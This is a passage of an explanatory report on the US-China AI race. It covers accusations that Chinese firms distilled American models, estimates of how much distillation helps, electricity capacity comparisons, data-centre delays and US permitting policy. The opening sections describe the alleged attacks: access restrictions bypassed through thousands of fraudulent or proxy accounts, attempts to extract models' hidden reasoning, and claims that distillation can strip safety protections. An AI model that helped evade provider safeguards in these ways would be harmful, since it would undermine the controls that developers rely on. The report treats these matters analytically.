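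In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

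Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, shared payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This evidence is specific, and a company can see a lot about who uses its servers. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, and it was already campaigning for tighter export controls.

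The White House took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about actors, mostly Chinese, who used proxy accounts to copy American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a passage in which he added that distillers could remove a model's safety protections.

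A week after K3's release in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models and using it on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety report on 9 June, five weeks before K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly in pretraining.

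The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It claims that these companies extracted billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

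For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills that each company targeted, but give no logs or counts. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have helped with the original V3 or R1, which were public by January 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but the stated period still ends before either American model was released. This error is a reason to trust the advisory's details less than its general claim.

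OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, and that people linked to Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign. OpenAI didn't know whether one actor was behind all of it, and warned that the attempts may not have succeeded. K3 came out on 16 July, so the requests on those two days can only have helped a later model.

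Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation. Beijing has called the accusations unfounded and says that many AI companies distil, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Some researchers outside the companies were also unconvinced by the accusation about K3, citing the lack of published evidence and K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

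Some unauthorised distillation very probably took place. Anthropic and OpenAI reported it separately, with different kinds of detail, and "everyone distils" is not a defence against an allegation of using thousands of fake accounts. The further claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development depends on how much the copied data helped.

### How much does distillation help?

For its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. With reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the model solved 47% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. When trained instead on outputs from the much larger R1, it solved 73%. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples for the second method, so Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges with Claude would be a substantial collection.

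However, a small model can gain more by learning from one 20 times its size than K3 could from Claude. Distillation also can't replace pretraining. If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total about 7 billion tokens. V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as many.

The same guess casts doubt on Anthropic's argument that export controls also limit distillation because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 7 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, which a single H100 could do in roughly 1,400 hours and a thousand could do in an hour and a half. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the model has to attempt each copied task many times, and for pretraining, without which there is no capable model to improve.

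The Insider reports that Greenblatt found K3 identifies itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but some of these could have come from the public internet, where they are common. The share of answers also doesn't show how much K3 learned from Claude's outputs.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, compared with 76% for the best American models. This gap could be a sign of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company that distilled Claude would get few examples of advanced hacking. Its model might then be strong at ordinary programming but weak at attacks, as K3 is.

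The explanation is plausible, but the lag in months doesn't support it well. If blocked requests were holding Chinese models back, the lag should be longer on cyber tasks than in general, but open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, about the same as the general Chinese lag. Hacking also uses much the same skills as ordinary programming, and K3 may just be worse at long, difficult problems.

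The best test of whether Chinese AI development depends mainly on distillation began in October 2026, with new safeguards from Anthropic. The company estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that these cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind as these defences take effect.

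By late November they did seem to be falling behind, but the test isn't clean because other things had changed too. The United States had made it harder to rent chips abroad, and American companies had released strong new models. The distillers may also have switched to another model. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Information's report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical records to confirm it.

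Differences in compute give a rough limit on how much distillation can have helped. Chinese companies are zero to five months closer to the frontier than expected from their hardware, depending on whether their compute disadvantage is six to one or 16 to one. Five months is equivalent to about tripling their compute. Distillation can explain only part of that gain, because the rest comes from concentrating on few models and from any chips the estimates missed. If efficiency gains reach China late, the limit rises to about seven or eight months. Distillation could therefore be very valuable, but it would be surprising if it were worth more than the chips.

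### Can a follower overtake?

China's seven-month lag supports two different conclusions. Sceptics of the infrastructure argument can say that the United States has many times China's computing power but leads by only seven months, so infrastructure decides little. Supporters can reply that China is close because its companies learn from what American companies pay to discover, and that a country that depends on this can't take the lead.

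Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute adds in The Korea Times that Chinese companies can then release what they have learned as capable open-weight models, which spread worldwide. The companies can learn some of this without fake accounts. OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024 showed everyone that training models to reason at length was worthwhile, and DeepSeek released R1 a few months later.

The record fits the second reading better. No Chinese model set an overall record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, and a preliminary estimate put K3 almost exactly on China's existing trend line. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion in its R1 report, calling distillation economical and effective but adding that further advances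 may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Still, "cannot overtake" is too strong. A follower can copy different skills from several leaders and end up ahead of any leader that is weak in one of them. By July, K3 had already passed the models of several American companies, though not those of the best two. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better than its teacher wherever a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. A company that follows because it lacks chips could stop following once it had enough.

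The two readings are also more compatible than they look, because more compute can decide who leads without making the lead large. This weakens the claim that the fastest builder wins decisively, but a small lead can still be valuable. An American company that sells the best model for seven months can earn a great deal, and a government might value seven months' warning of what a rival's models will soon be able to do.

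### If AI does the research

Compute could matter much more once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. At present, a Chinese company can partly make up for scarce chips by hiring good researchers. But if the researchers are programs running on chips, a company with a tenth of the compute also has a tenth of the research staff. The leader would also have good reason to keep its best model and its discoveries private, so efficiency gains would spread more slowly.

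The effect might not show up in the lag at first. Suppose AI researchers raise the leader's efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year, while the follower's stays at threefold and both sides' compute still grows fivefold a year. A tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to 33-fold after one year and 111-fold after two, but the lag would grow only from ten months to 11 and then 14. A government that tracked only the lag would notice little change in the first year.

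McGuire thinks this may already have begun, since American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. So far, the measured trend gives little support for this view. The Chinese lag shrank in the first half of 2026, even though American companies had better coding tools than ever.

Automated researchers may also need more chips than they save, because they would have to test their ideas, and many of them sharing one cluster would spend much of their time waiting. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from AI companies' spending whether research labour can substitute for compute. In one version of their model it could do so easily, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could not. In the second case, compute would limit everyone's progress, and the leader would be less likely to pull ahead suddenly.

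Followers can use American research tools too, if they can get access. The September advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its internal software.

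## Is electricity what holds American AI back?

Electricity delays American AI data centres, often by a year or more, but it hasn't kept American companies from adding computing power far faster than Chinese ones. China's new power plants can generate roughly five to seven times as much as America's, and its AI data centres would use only a few percent of that. The American problem is mostly getting power to a particular site by a particular date. Companies with enough money can often get around it by buying turbines, as long as turbines are available.

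### What 429 gigawatts can generate

Lehane's comparison of 429 gigawatts with 51 uses nameplate capacity, the most the plants can produce at once, rather than the electricity they generate over time. One gigawatt of capacity running nonstop for a year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. China's nuclear plants ran for the equivalent of 7,858 hours at full power in 2025, out of a possible 8,760, according to World Energy's *PK of Capacity Factors of China's Nuclear Power Units in 2025* (2026). Wind and solar farms run for the equivalent of far fewer full-power hours, and they made up 83% of the capacity China added in 2024. Coal and gas plants accounted for 54 gigawatts of the added capacity, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal.

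China built even more in 2025. The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) puts the official total at 543 gigawatts, including 315 of solar and 119 of wind. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, counted 550 gigawatts, as Chinese state television reported in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). Coal plants accounted for a record 95 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (2026).

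To turn these figures into electricity, we need to know how long each type of plant runs.

- Wind and solar supplied 22% of China's output in 2025 and had 1,840 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Total output was 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, a figure from Yew and Wen (2026), in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*. So an average of about 1,620 gigawatts over the year generated some 2,330 TWh, which is 1,440 hours at full power.
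- Thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, generated 6,290 TWh, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years* (2026). Their capacity grew by 6.3% to 1,539 gigawatts, Mysteel's *NEA* (2026) reports, so they averaged about 4,200 hours.

| Plants China added in 2025 | Capacity | Hours at full power | Generation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
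| Wind and solar | 434 GW | 1,440 | 625 TWh |
| Coal | 95 GW | 4,200 | 400 TWh |
| Gas, hydro, nuclear and other | 14 GW | 4,200 (assumed) | 60 TWh |
| Total | 543 GW | | 1,085 TWh |

That equals 124 gigawatts running constantly, less than a quarter of the nameplate figure. With the same operating hours, the 429 gigawatts of 2024 can generate about 820 TWh a year.

The American figure shrinks too. The United States added nearly 40 gigawatts of solar in 2024, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. If American solar farms run for 2,000 hours a year and the other 11 gigawatts for 3,500, roughly the average for all American plants, the 51 gigawatts can generate about 120 TWh a year. If all of it ran for 3,500 hours, it would generate 180 TWh. China's advantage in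 2024 was therefore between 4.6 and 6.8 to one, so OpenAI's comparison of nameplate capacity, 8.4 to one, exaggerates the gap, but not by much.

American additions have probably stayed at about that level. Texas has added 62 gigawatts since 2020, nearly a quarter of the national total, according to Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand*. That implies about 250 gigawatts nationwide, or a little over 40 a year. A quarter of the capacity Texas added is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any.

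China will probably add less generating capacity in 2026 than it did in 2025. The Council expects about 400 gigawatts, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Under its five-year plan, China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 a year, which is little more than half of what it added in 2025. If China adds no more than planned, the electron gap will shrink even without any change in the United States.

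The Council also publishes a stricter measure, which American advocates don't mention. It counted only about 100 of the 400 gigawatts or more that it forecast in February as effective capacity, roughly what the grid can rely on when demand is high. Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, adds that this effective capacity about equals the expected growth in peak demand, and that some provinces would be short at peak times in summer without power from their neighbours. China has plenty of electricity over the year, but its spare capacity at the busiest hours isn't growing.

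### How much of it does AI need?

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Roughly three-quarters of the most advanced computing clusters are in the United States, which suggests about 22 gigawatts there. China has about 11% of AI compute measured in gigawatts, or a little over 3 gigawatts.

| | China | United States |
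|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |
| What those plants can generate in a year | 820 TWh | 120–180 TWh |
| AI data centres at the end of 2025 | 3 GW | 22 GW |
| Their use at full power all year | 30 TWh | 190 TWh |

The power plants that China added in 2024 could run all its AI data centres 27 times over, while those that America added could not quite run all of its own once. Advocates of the infrastructure claim are right that electricity is much tighter in the United States, but this is mainly because America has seven times as much AI to power. Tighter supply is therefore weak evidence that America is falling behind.

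China doesn't use all the electricity its plants could generate. Its consumption rose by 5% in 2025, about 500 TWh, or half of what that year's new plants can generate annually. Thermal output fell by 1%, although coal capacity grew by a record amount. If China ran its thermal plants for 10% more hours, it would generate another 650 TWh, over 20 times what its AI data centres need. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs that year and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

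### The waits for wires and turbines

Some American developers say electricity is a major constraint. In an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest issue was power, not a glut of computing. Elon Musk has called electricity the key constraint on AI's growth. Both men's companies buy huge numbers of chips and would gain from public help with power, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problem. But Nadella was also telling his investors about a limit on Microsoft's sales, which chief executives are reluctant to do.

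Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. In 2024, the median large project waited 30 months for its request to be approved and another 35 months to start operating. The United States built 700 miles of new transmission line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016. China added 47,529 kilometres, or about 29,500 miles, in 2025, though the Chinese count probably includes lower-voltage lines.

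Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, up from one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order and have too few skilled workers to increase production quickly. Many of the parts come from China, so the United States partly depends on its rival for the equipment it needs to close the gap in electricity supply. Delivery of a large gas turbine takes two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

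These are mostly problems with delivering electricity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. This is consistent with the national averages. America has 1,251 gigawatts of capacity and generates about 500 gigawatts on average, so most plants could run more outside the busiest hours. But a developer in Virginia can't use that spare power if the local substation is full.

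New generating capacity is therefore a poor policy target on its own. Lehane's 100 gigawatts a year would help only if the grid could also carry the power to where developers want it, and a solar farm at the back of a five-year queue supplies no power while it waits.

### How reliable are the forecasts of a shortfall?

Morgan Stanley's forecast that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028 is probably the best-known estimate. A projected shortfall is forecast demand minus forecast supply, so it can be badly wrong even if both forecasts are fairly good. The Energy Department found that major projections of extra data-centre demand by 2030 ranged from 35 to 108 gigawatts, according to the America First Policy Institute. That 73-gigawatt range is larger than the shortfall Morgan Stanley forecasts.

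The forecast will also be hard to check. A data centre that can't get power doesn't open, so nobody will be able to measure a 49-gigawatt shortfall. The shortage would appear as late openings, higher prices and projects that moved elsewhere.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* relies instead on SemiAnalysis, which tracks chip orders and individual building projects. The paper concludes that more than 80 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds could open in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. A list of projects is good evidence for the next year or two, but it includes some that will never open. The electricity figure also looks too high, since 80 gigawatts running every hour of the year would use only 701 TWh. The 80 gigawatts may leave out cooling, which could explain part of the gap, but the sites would still have to run at nearly full power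 all the time.

EPRI, the power industry's research institute, worked with Epoch AI to model how much power AI itself needs, including for the largest training runs. According to S&P Global, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) put American AI demand at about 5 gigawatts in August 2025 and forecast more than 50 by 2030. Epoch AI's later estimate of world demand implies that the United States was using about 22 gigawatts a few months after that August. The two estimates may define AI demand differently. But if the larger one is right, demand would only have to slightly more than double in five years to reach 50 gigawatts, so the 2030 forecast is probably too low.

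RAND's projection of 117 gigawatts of AI power demand worldwide by 2028, which Anthropic used, has held up reasonably well so far. Reaching that from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would take growth of about 57% a year. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025 while chips became about 40% more efficient, so power capacity roughly doubled that year. Demand could therefore still reach RAND's figure even if growth slowed considerably.

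McKinsey's *Powering AI*, which combines demand scenarios with a state-by-state study of the grid, estimates that companies are building American data centres fast enough to need almost 30 more gigawatts of power each year. The plants added in 2024 can supply only 14 to 20 gigawatts on average. If McKinsey is right, meeting that demand will require building plants faster than in 2024 or getting more output from old ones.

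Forecasters have also badly overestimated electricity demand before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and investors lost money. The AI forecasts are at least based on chips that companies have already bought, but longer-range forecasts depend more on customers continuing to pay for AI.

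Epoch AI's view has changed. In 2024, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* named power as the constraint likely to limit scaling first, ahead of chip manufacturing. In December 2025, four Epoch researchers published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". The two positions are compatible, because power can be the first thing to run short even if companies willing to pay for more can get it.

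### Ways around the queue

AI companies are willing to pay because electricity is a small part of their costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it usually costs less than 10% of an American AI data centre's revenue, and less than 5% under their main assumptions. New Street Research, an investment research firm, estimates that the chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs.

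The most common way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate power on site, usually with gas. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site power in Ohio. Developers can typically get this equipment in one to two years, and it can let a site open a year or more earlier. Developers expect to use on-site power at about 30% of planned American data centres, according to the energy research firm Cleanview.

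However, on-site gas costs more than grid power in most places, and a site that must never lose power also needs spare turbines or batteries. Gas also pollutes. Google is building a gas plant for a data centre in Texas that could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Few contractors have built several gigawatts of on-site power. Smaller turbines are still available fairly quickly, but supplies are tightening, so a company planning to open a site in 2028 may have to wait for them too.

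Solar farms with batteries avoid the wait for turbines but need a lot of land. Google is building a cluster in Minnesota with 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and storage beside it. The University of Houston's *Growing the US electricity system* forecasts that natural gas, solar and batteries will meet most of the extra demand in the short and medium term, with nuclear and advanced geothermal power coming later.

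Flexible demand could provide more than any of these. Engineers design grids for their busiest hours, so much of the capacity is idle for most of the year. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres cut their use of grid power 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, a data centre could use batteries, postpone some training or move work to another region. OpenAI already designs its Stargate data centres to use less power at peak times, according to Lehane.

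The grid could carry the 110 gigawatts in principle, but operators can't interrupt every service for hours at a time, and the new sites still need substations and local lines. Texas gives some reason for optimism. Its grid operator lets power plants connect before it has finished upgrading the lines, as long as they cut output when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the country.

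The queues also look longer than they are because developers often ask several utilities for power and build only where they get it first. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when the developer has to pay to stay in the queue. Wood Mackenzie estimates that grid operators will serve only 28% of more than 1,000 gigawatts of requests, which the Global Times used as evidence of American weakness. But if two-thirds of the requests aren't serious, about 333 gigawatts are, and serving 280 would meet 84% of the serious demand.

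Companies have opened a lot of capacity despite the delays. If the world's AI power capacity doubled in 2025, it grew by about 15 gigawatts, of which about 11 were probably American. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received a permit for its gas turbines within two weeks of applying and was using more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. Amazon's site in New Carlisle had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months and passed a gigawatt in 2026.

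Power may still have been holding some companies back despite this record. Epoch AI's totals include chips that have been delivered but may not have electricity yet, and companies might have built more with quicker connections. Planned capacity also far exceeds what is open. In April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts operating, compared with more than 9 planned for 2029. But the record does rule out the strongest version of the shortage claim, that American AI will soon stop growing because the country can't power it.

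### What does a year's delay cost?

Time to power, the time from deciding to build a data centre until it has electricity, matters more to developers than the price of the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded this from a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, not including China.

The model adds up 12 years of costs and revenue for a site filled with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, plus the value of the business at the end. The owner earns $10 for each hour of a chip's time at first, sells 70% of the hours and replaces the chips every four years. The model assumes revenue is the same everywhere. For each country, it averages the case where the owner uses on-site gas until the grid connection is ready and the case where the owner waits for the grid.

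An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions, and each change below reduces that value.

| Change to an American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
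| On-site turbines at twice the price | $168 million |

A company should pay double the usual price for electricity if that lets it open a data center a year earlier, which is why so many use on-site gas generation.

The $550 million loss is only 5.5% of the site's value, and most of it follows from the discount rate. Investors prefer money sooner, so the model reduces the value of income by about 6% for every year it is late. If a $10 billion business starts a year later, its value today falls by $10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06), or $566 million, which is nearly the same as the model's result. With a discount rate of 10%, the loss would be about $900 million.

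So the model mostly measures the cost of waiting for the same profits. It leaves out the cost of losing customers to a rival in the meantime, which the infrastructure argument depends on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do discuss this risk, pointing out that a developer with more compute can build better AI models and use them to develop the next ones. That effect could be much larger than 5.5%, but the model provides no evidence of its size.

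Demand matters more than speed. A 5% increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%, which more than makes up for a year's delay. The paper acknowledges this and describes time as the most important factor on the supply side only. It also warns against using public money to subsidise electricity for such a profitable industry, which weakens the argument of companies that cite the race when asking for tax credits.

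The country comparison is useful but rough. A typical large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates rely partly on dates that developers have announced. They also leave out the land permits and planning that come before construction, so they would not reflect a permit reform that shortened that stage. The American figure mainly reflects places where it is easy to build, such as Texas.

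### Can cheap power make up for scarce chips?

China could have the fastest time to power in the world and still gain little from it, because a data centre earns nothing without chips. In the Carnegie model, a developer in any of the ten countries can buy the same NVIDIA chips at about the same price, which is a reasonable assumption for Finland or India but wrong for China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China has "more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce".

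The model can be used to estimate how much cheap, quickly available electricity is worth. In it, doubling the price of power costs a site $441 million, so free power should save about the same amount. Opening a year sooner adds about $550 million. Together these would raise the site's value by roughly a tenth.

For work that is mostly arithmetic, a Huawei Ascend 950 needs about 3.4 times as much electricity as an NVIDIA B300, so 100 megawatts of Ascends would do about 30% as much of this work as 100 megawatts of B300s. Even free electricity wouldn't come close to making up for the missing 70%. For the part of inference that depends on memory speed, the two chips use about the same power, so cheap electricity would be a real but small advantage.

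A Chinese company that cares about capability more than profit could accept inefficient chips and use more power. To match the 22 gigawatts of American AI data centres, China might need 45 to 75 gigawatts, or about 390 to 660 TWh a year. The power plants it added in 2025 could supply that. But Huawei makes too few chips to use that much power. All the AI chips it will make in 2026 need about 2 gigawatts, including cooling, so at that rate it would take more than 20 years to make enough to use even 45 gigawatts.

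Musk has predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it generates so much electricity. That would require Chinese factories to make many times more chips than they do today, or American suppliers to sell chips to China. If either happened, electricity would not slow China down.

By the same reasoning, American delays matter more than the comparison with China suggests. American companies can buy the chips, so every month that a site waits for a transformer leaves them with less compute than they could have had. That would be true even if China had no spare electricity, so the loss is best measured against what American companies could otherwise have built, not against the 429 gigawatts.

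### Would data centres in allied countries do?

If American companies can't get power at home quickly enough, they can build abroad. The Energy Secretary's advisory board has warned that some are considering it, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Carnegie's model suggests they would lose little by going to the right country. The Emirates rank only 3.5% above the United States in value. If American projects took a year longer, Finland, Canada and India would also be better places to build.

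Many allies are slower, though. An American company that moved a project to Germany to avoid a one-year delay in Texas would probably open it six months later than if it had waited. The European Union had received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" by June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one. Europe's publicly known large AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

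The size of the shortfall is also a problem. A shortfall of 49 gigawatts would come to about 430 TWh a year, which is more than half of what all the Gulf states generated in 2023 and 23% of what India did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the United States, its main allies and India together generate much more electricity than China, but most of it already has users. A shortfall of 10 gigawatts, or 88 TWh a year, would be much easier to spread across several countries.

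The Gulf is the quickest place to build but also the most dangerous. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In the model, an Emirati site would be worth 7.8% less than an American one if a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, and 1.7% less if the conflict were short. These figures include higher costs and delays, but not the risk of a missile destroying a data centre and its chips.

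Foreign sites would suit some kinds of American computing better than others. A host government could cut off a site in a crisis, which is a strong reason to keep military and intelligence computing at home. That risk matters much less for computing used to answer customers' questions, and most of the computing that AI companies need to add could go to a reliable ally.

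## What has the argument changed in American permitting and public investment?

The race with China has helped produce two presidential orders, new demands on grid operators and some public funding. The largest legal change, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, was the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades, but its sponsors had argued for it mainly on the grounds of energy prices and jobs. A month earlier, voters in dozens of towns had restricted data centres. There is no good evidence yet that any of the federal measures has made an AI data centre open sooner.

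| Measure | Reason given | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order on AI infrastructure, January 2025 | Not becoming "dependent on other countries' infrastructure" | Revoked in July 2025 |
| Trump's order on data-centre permitting, July 2025 | "Technological dominance" and national security | In force |
| The Energy Department's direction on connecting large users, October 2025 | Electricity for AI and manufacturing | The regulator chose regional orders over a national rule |
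| SPEED Act | Faster environmental reviews | Passed the House in December 2025, then overtaken by the law below |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) | Cheaper energy, jobs and "energy independence" | Law since 3 December |

Neither presidential order names China, though both are about staying ahead of rivals. Officials have made the link to China more openly in speeches. The Congressional Research Service paper *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) notes that the administration and much of the technology industry see a slow grid as a hurdle to American competitiveness in AI.

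### The orders of 2025

Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on federal land that developers could lease for frontier AI data centres. The developers would pay for everything and supply enough clean power to cover their use.

Trump's order dropped the clean-power condition. It covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and the power plants and lines that serve them. It tells agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review, and to presume that a project needs no review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) if federal money pays for less than half of it. It opens a federal programme that sets a public timetable for each permit, and calls for the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives.

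An executive order like this can only direct federal agencies, within the laws Congress has passed. It can't overrule a city's zoning or a state's air permit, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order after six months.

The plan to use federal land continued after the change of president. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It had earlier said it wanted data centres running on its land by the end of 2027, so even on schedule, none would have opened under the policy by December 2026.

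### A direction to the grid regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity and the lines that carry it between states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely exercised power to propose that FERC set national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the grid. He asked for a decision by the end of April 2026. The secretary can propose a rule and set a date for a decision, but FERC is an independent commission and decides for itself.

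On 18 June, FERC issued "show cause" orders instead of a national rule. The orders require the six regional grid operators under its authority to prove that their rules for large users are adequate or to propose better ones. The operators had until 17 August to answer, and a large user for this purpose is a single new site drawing at least 50 megawatts at its peak, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The aim is to handle connection requests within 90 days instead of years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. In exchange, data centres might have to supply their own power or cut their use when the grid is under strain, and they would pay for the upgrades they need.

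This was less than the administration had wanted, but Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that it put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

By October the 90-day aim had not been realised, and the difficulty with this approach was plain. PJM, the largest grid operator, which serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, had proposed cutting off large users during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).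 States regulate local lines and retail sales, so an operator that sets terms for data centres to connect them quickly can easily intrude on state authority.

FERC has probably achieved more with data centres beside power plants. Suppose a 500-megawatt data centre gets 400 megawatts from the plant next door. Under an ordinary contract, the grid must still be able to supply all 500. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer contracts that limit how much such a customer may draw from the grid, perhaps to 100 megawatts in this case, so that fewer grid upgrades are needed before the site can open. FERC largely upheld that decision in June, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

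### The permitting law

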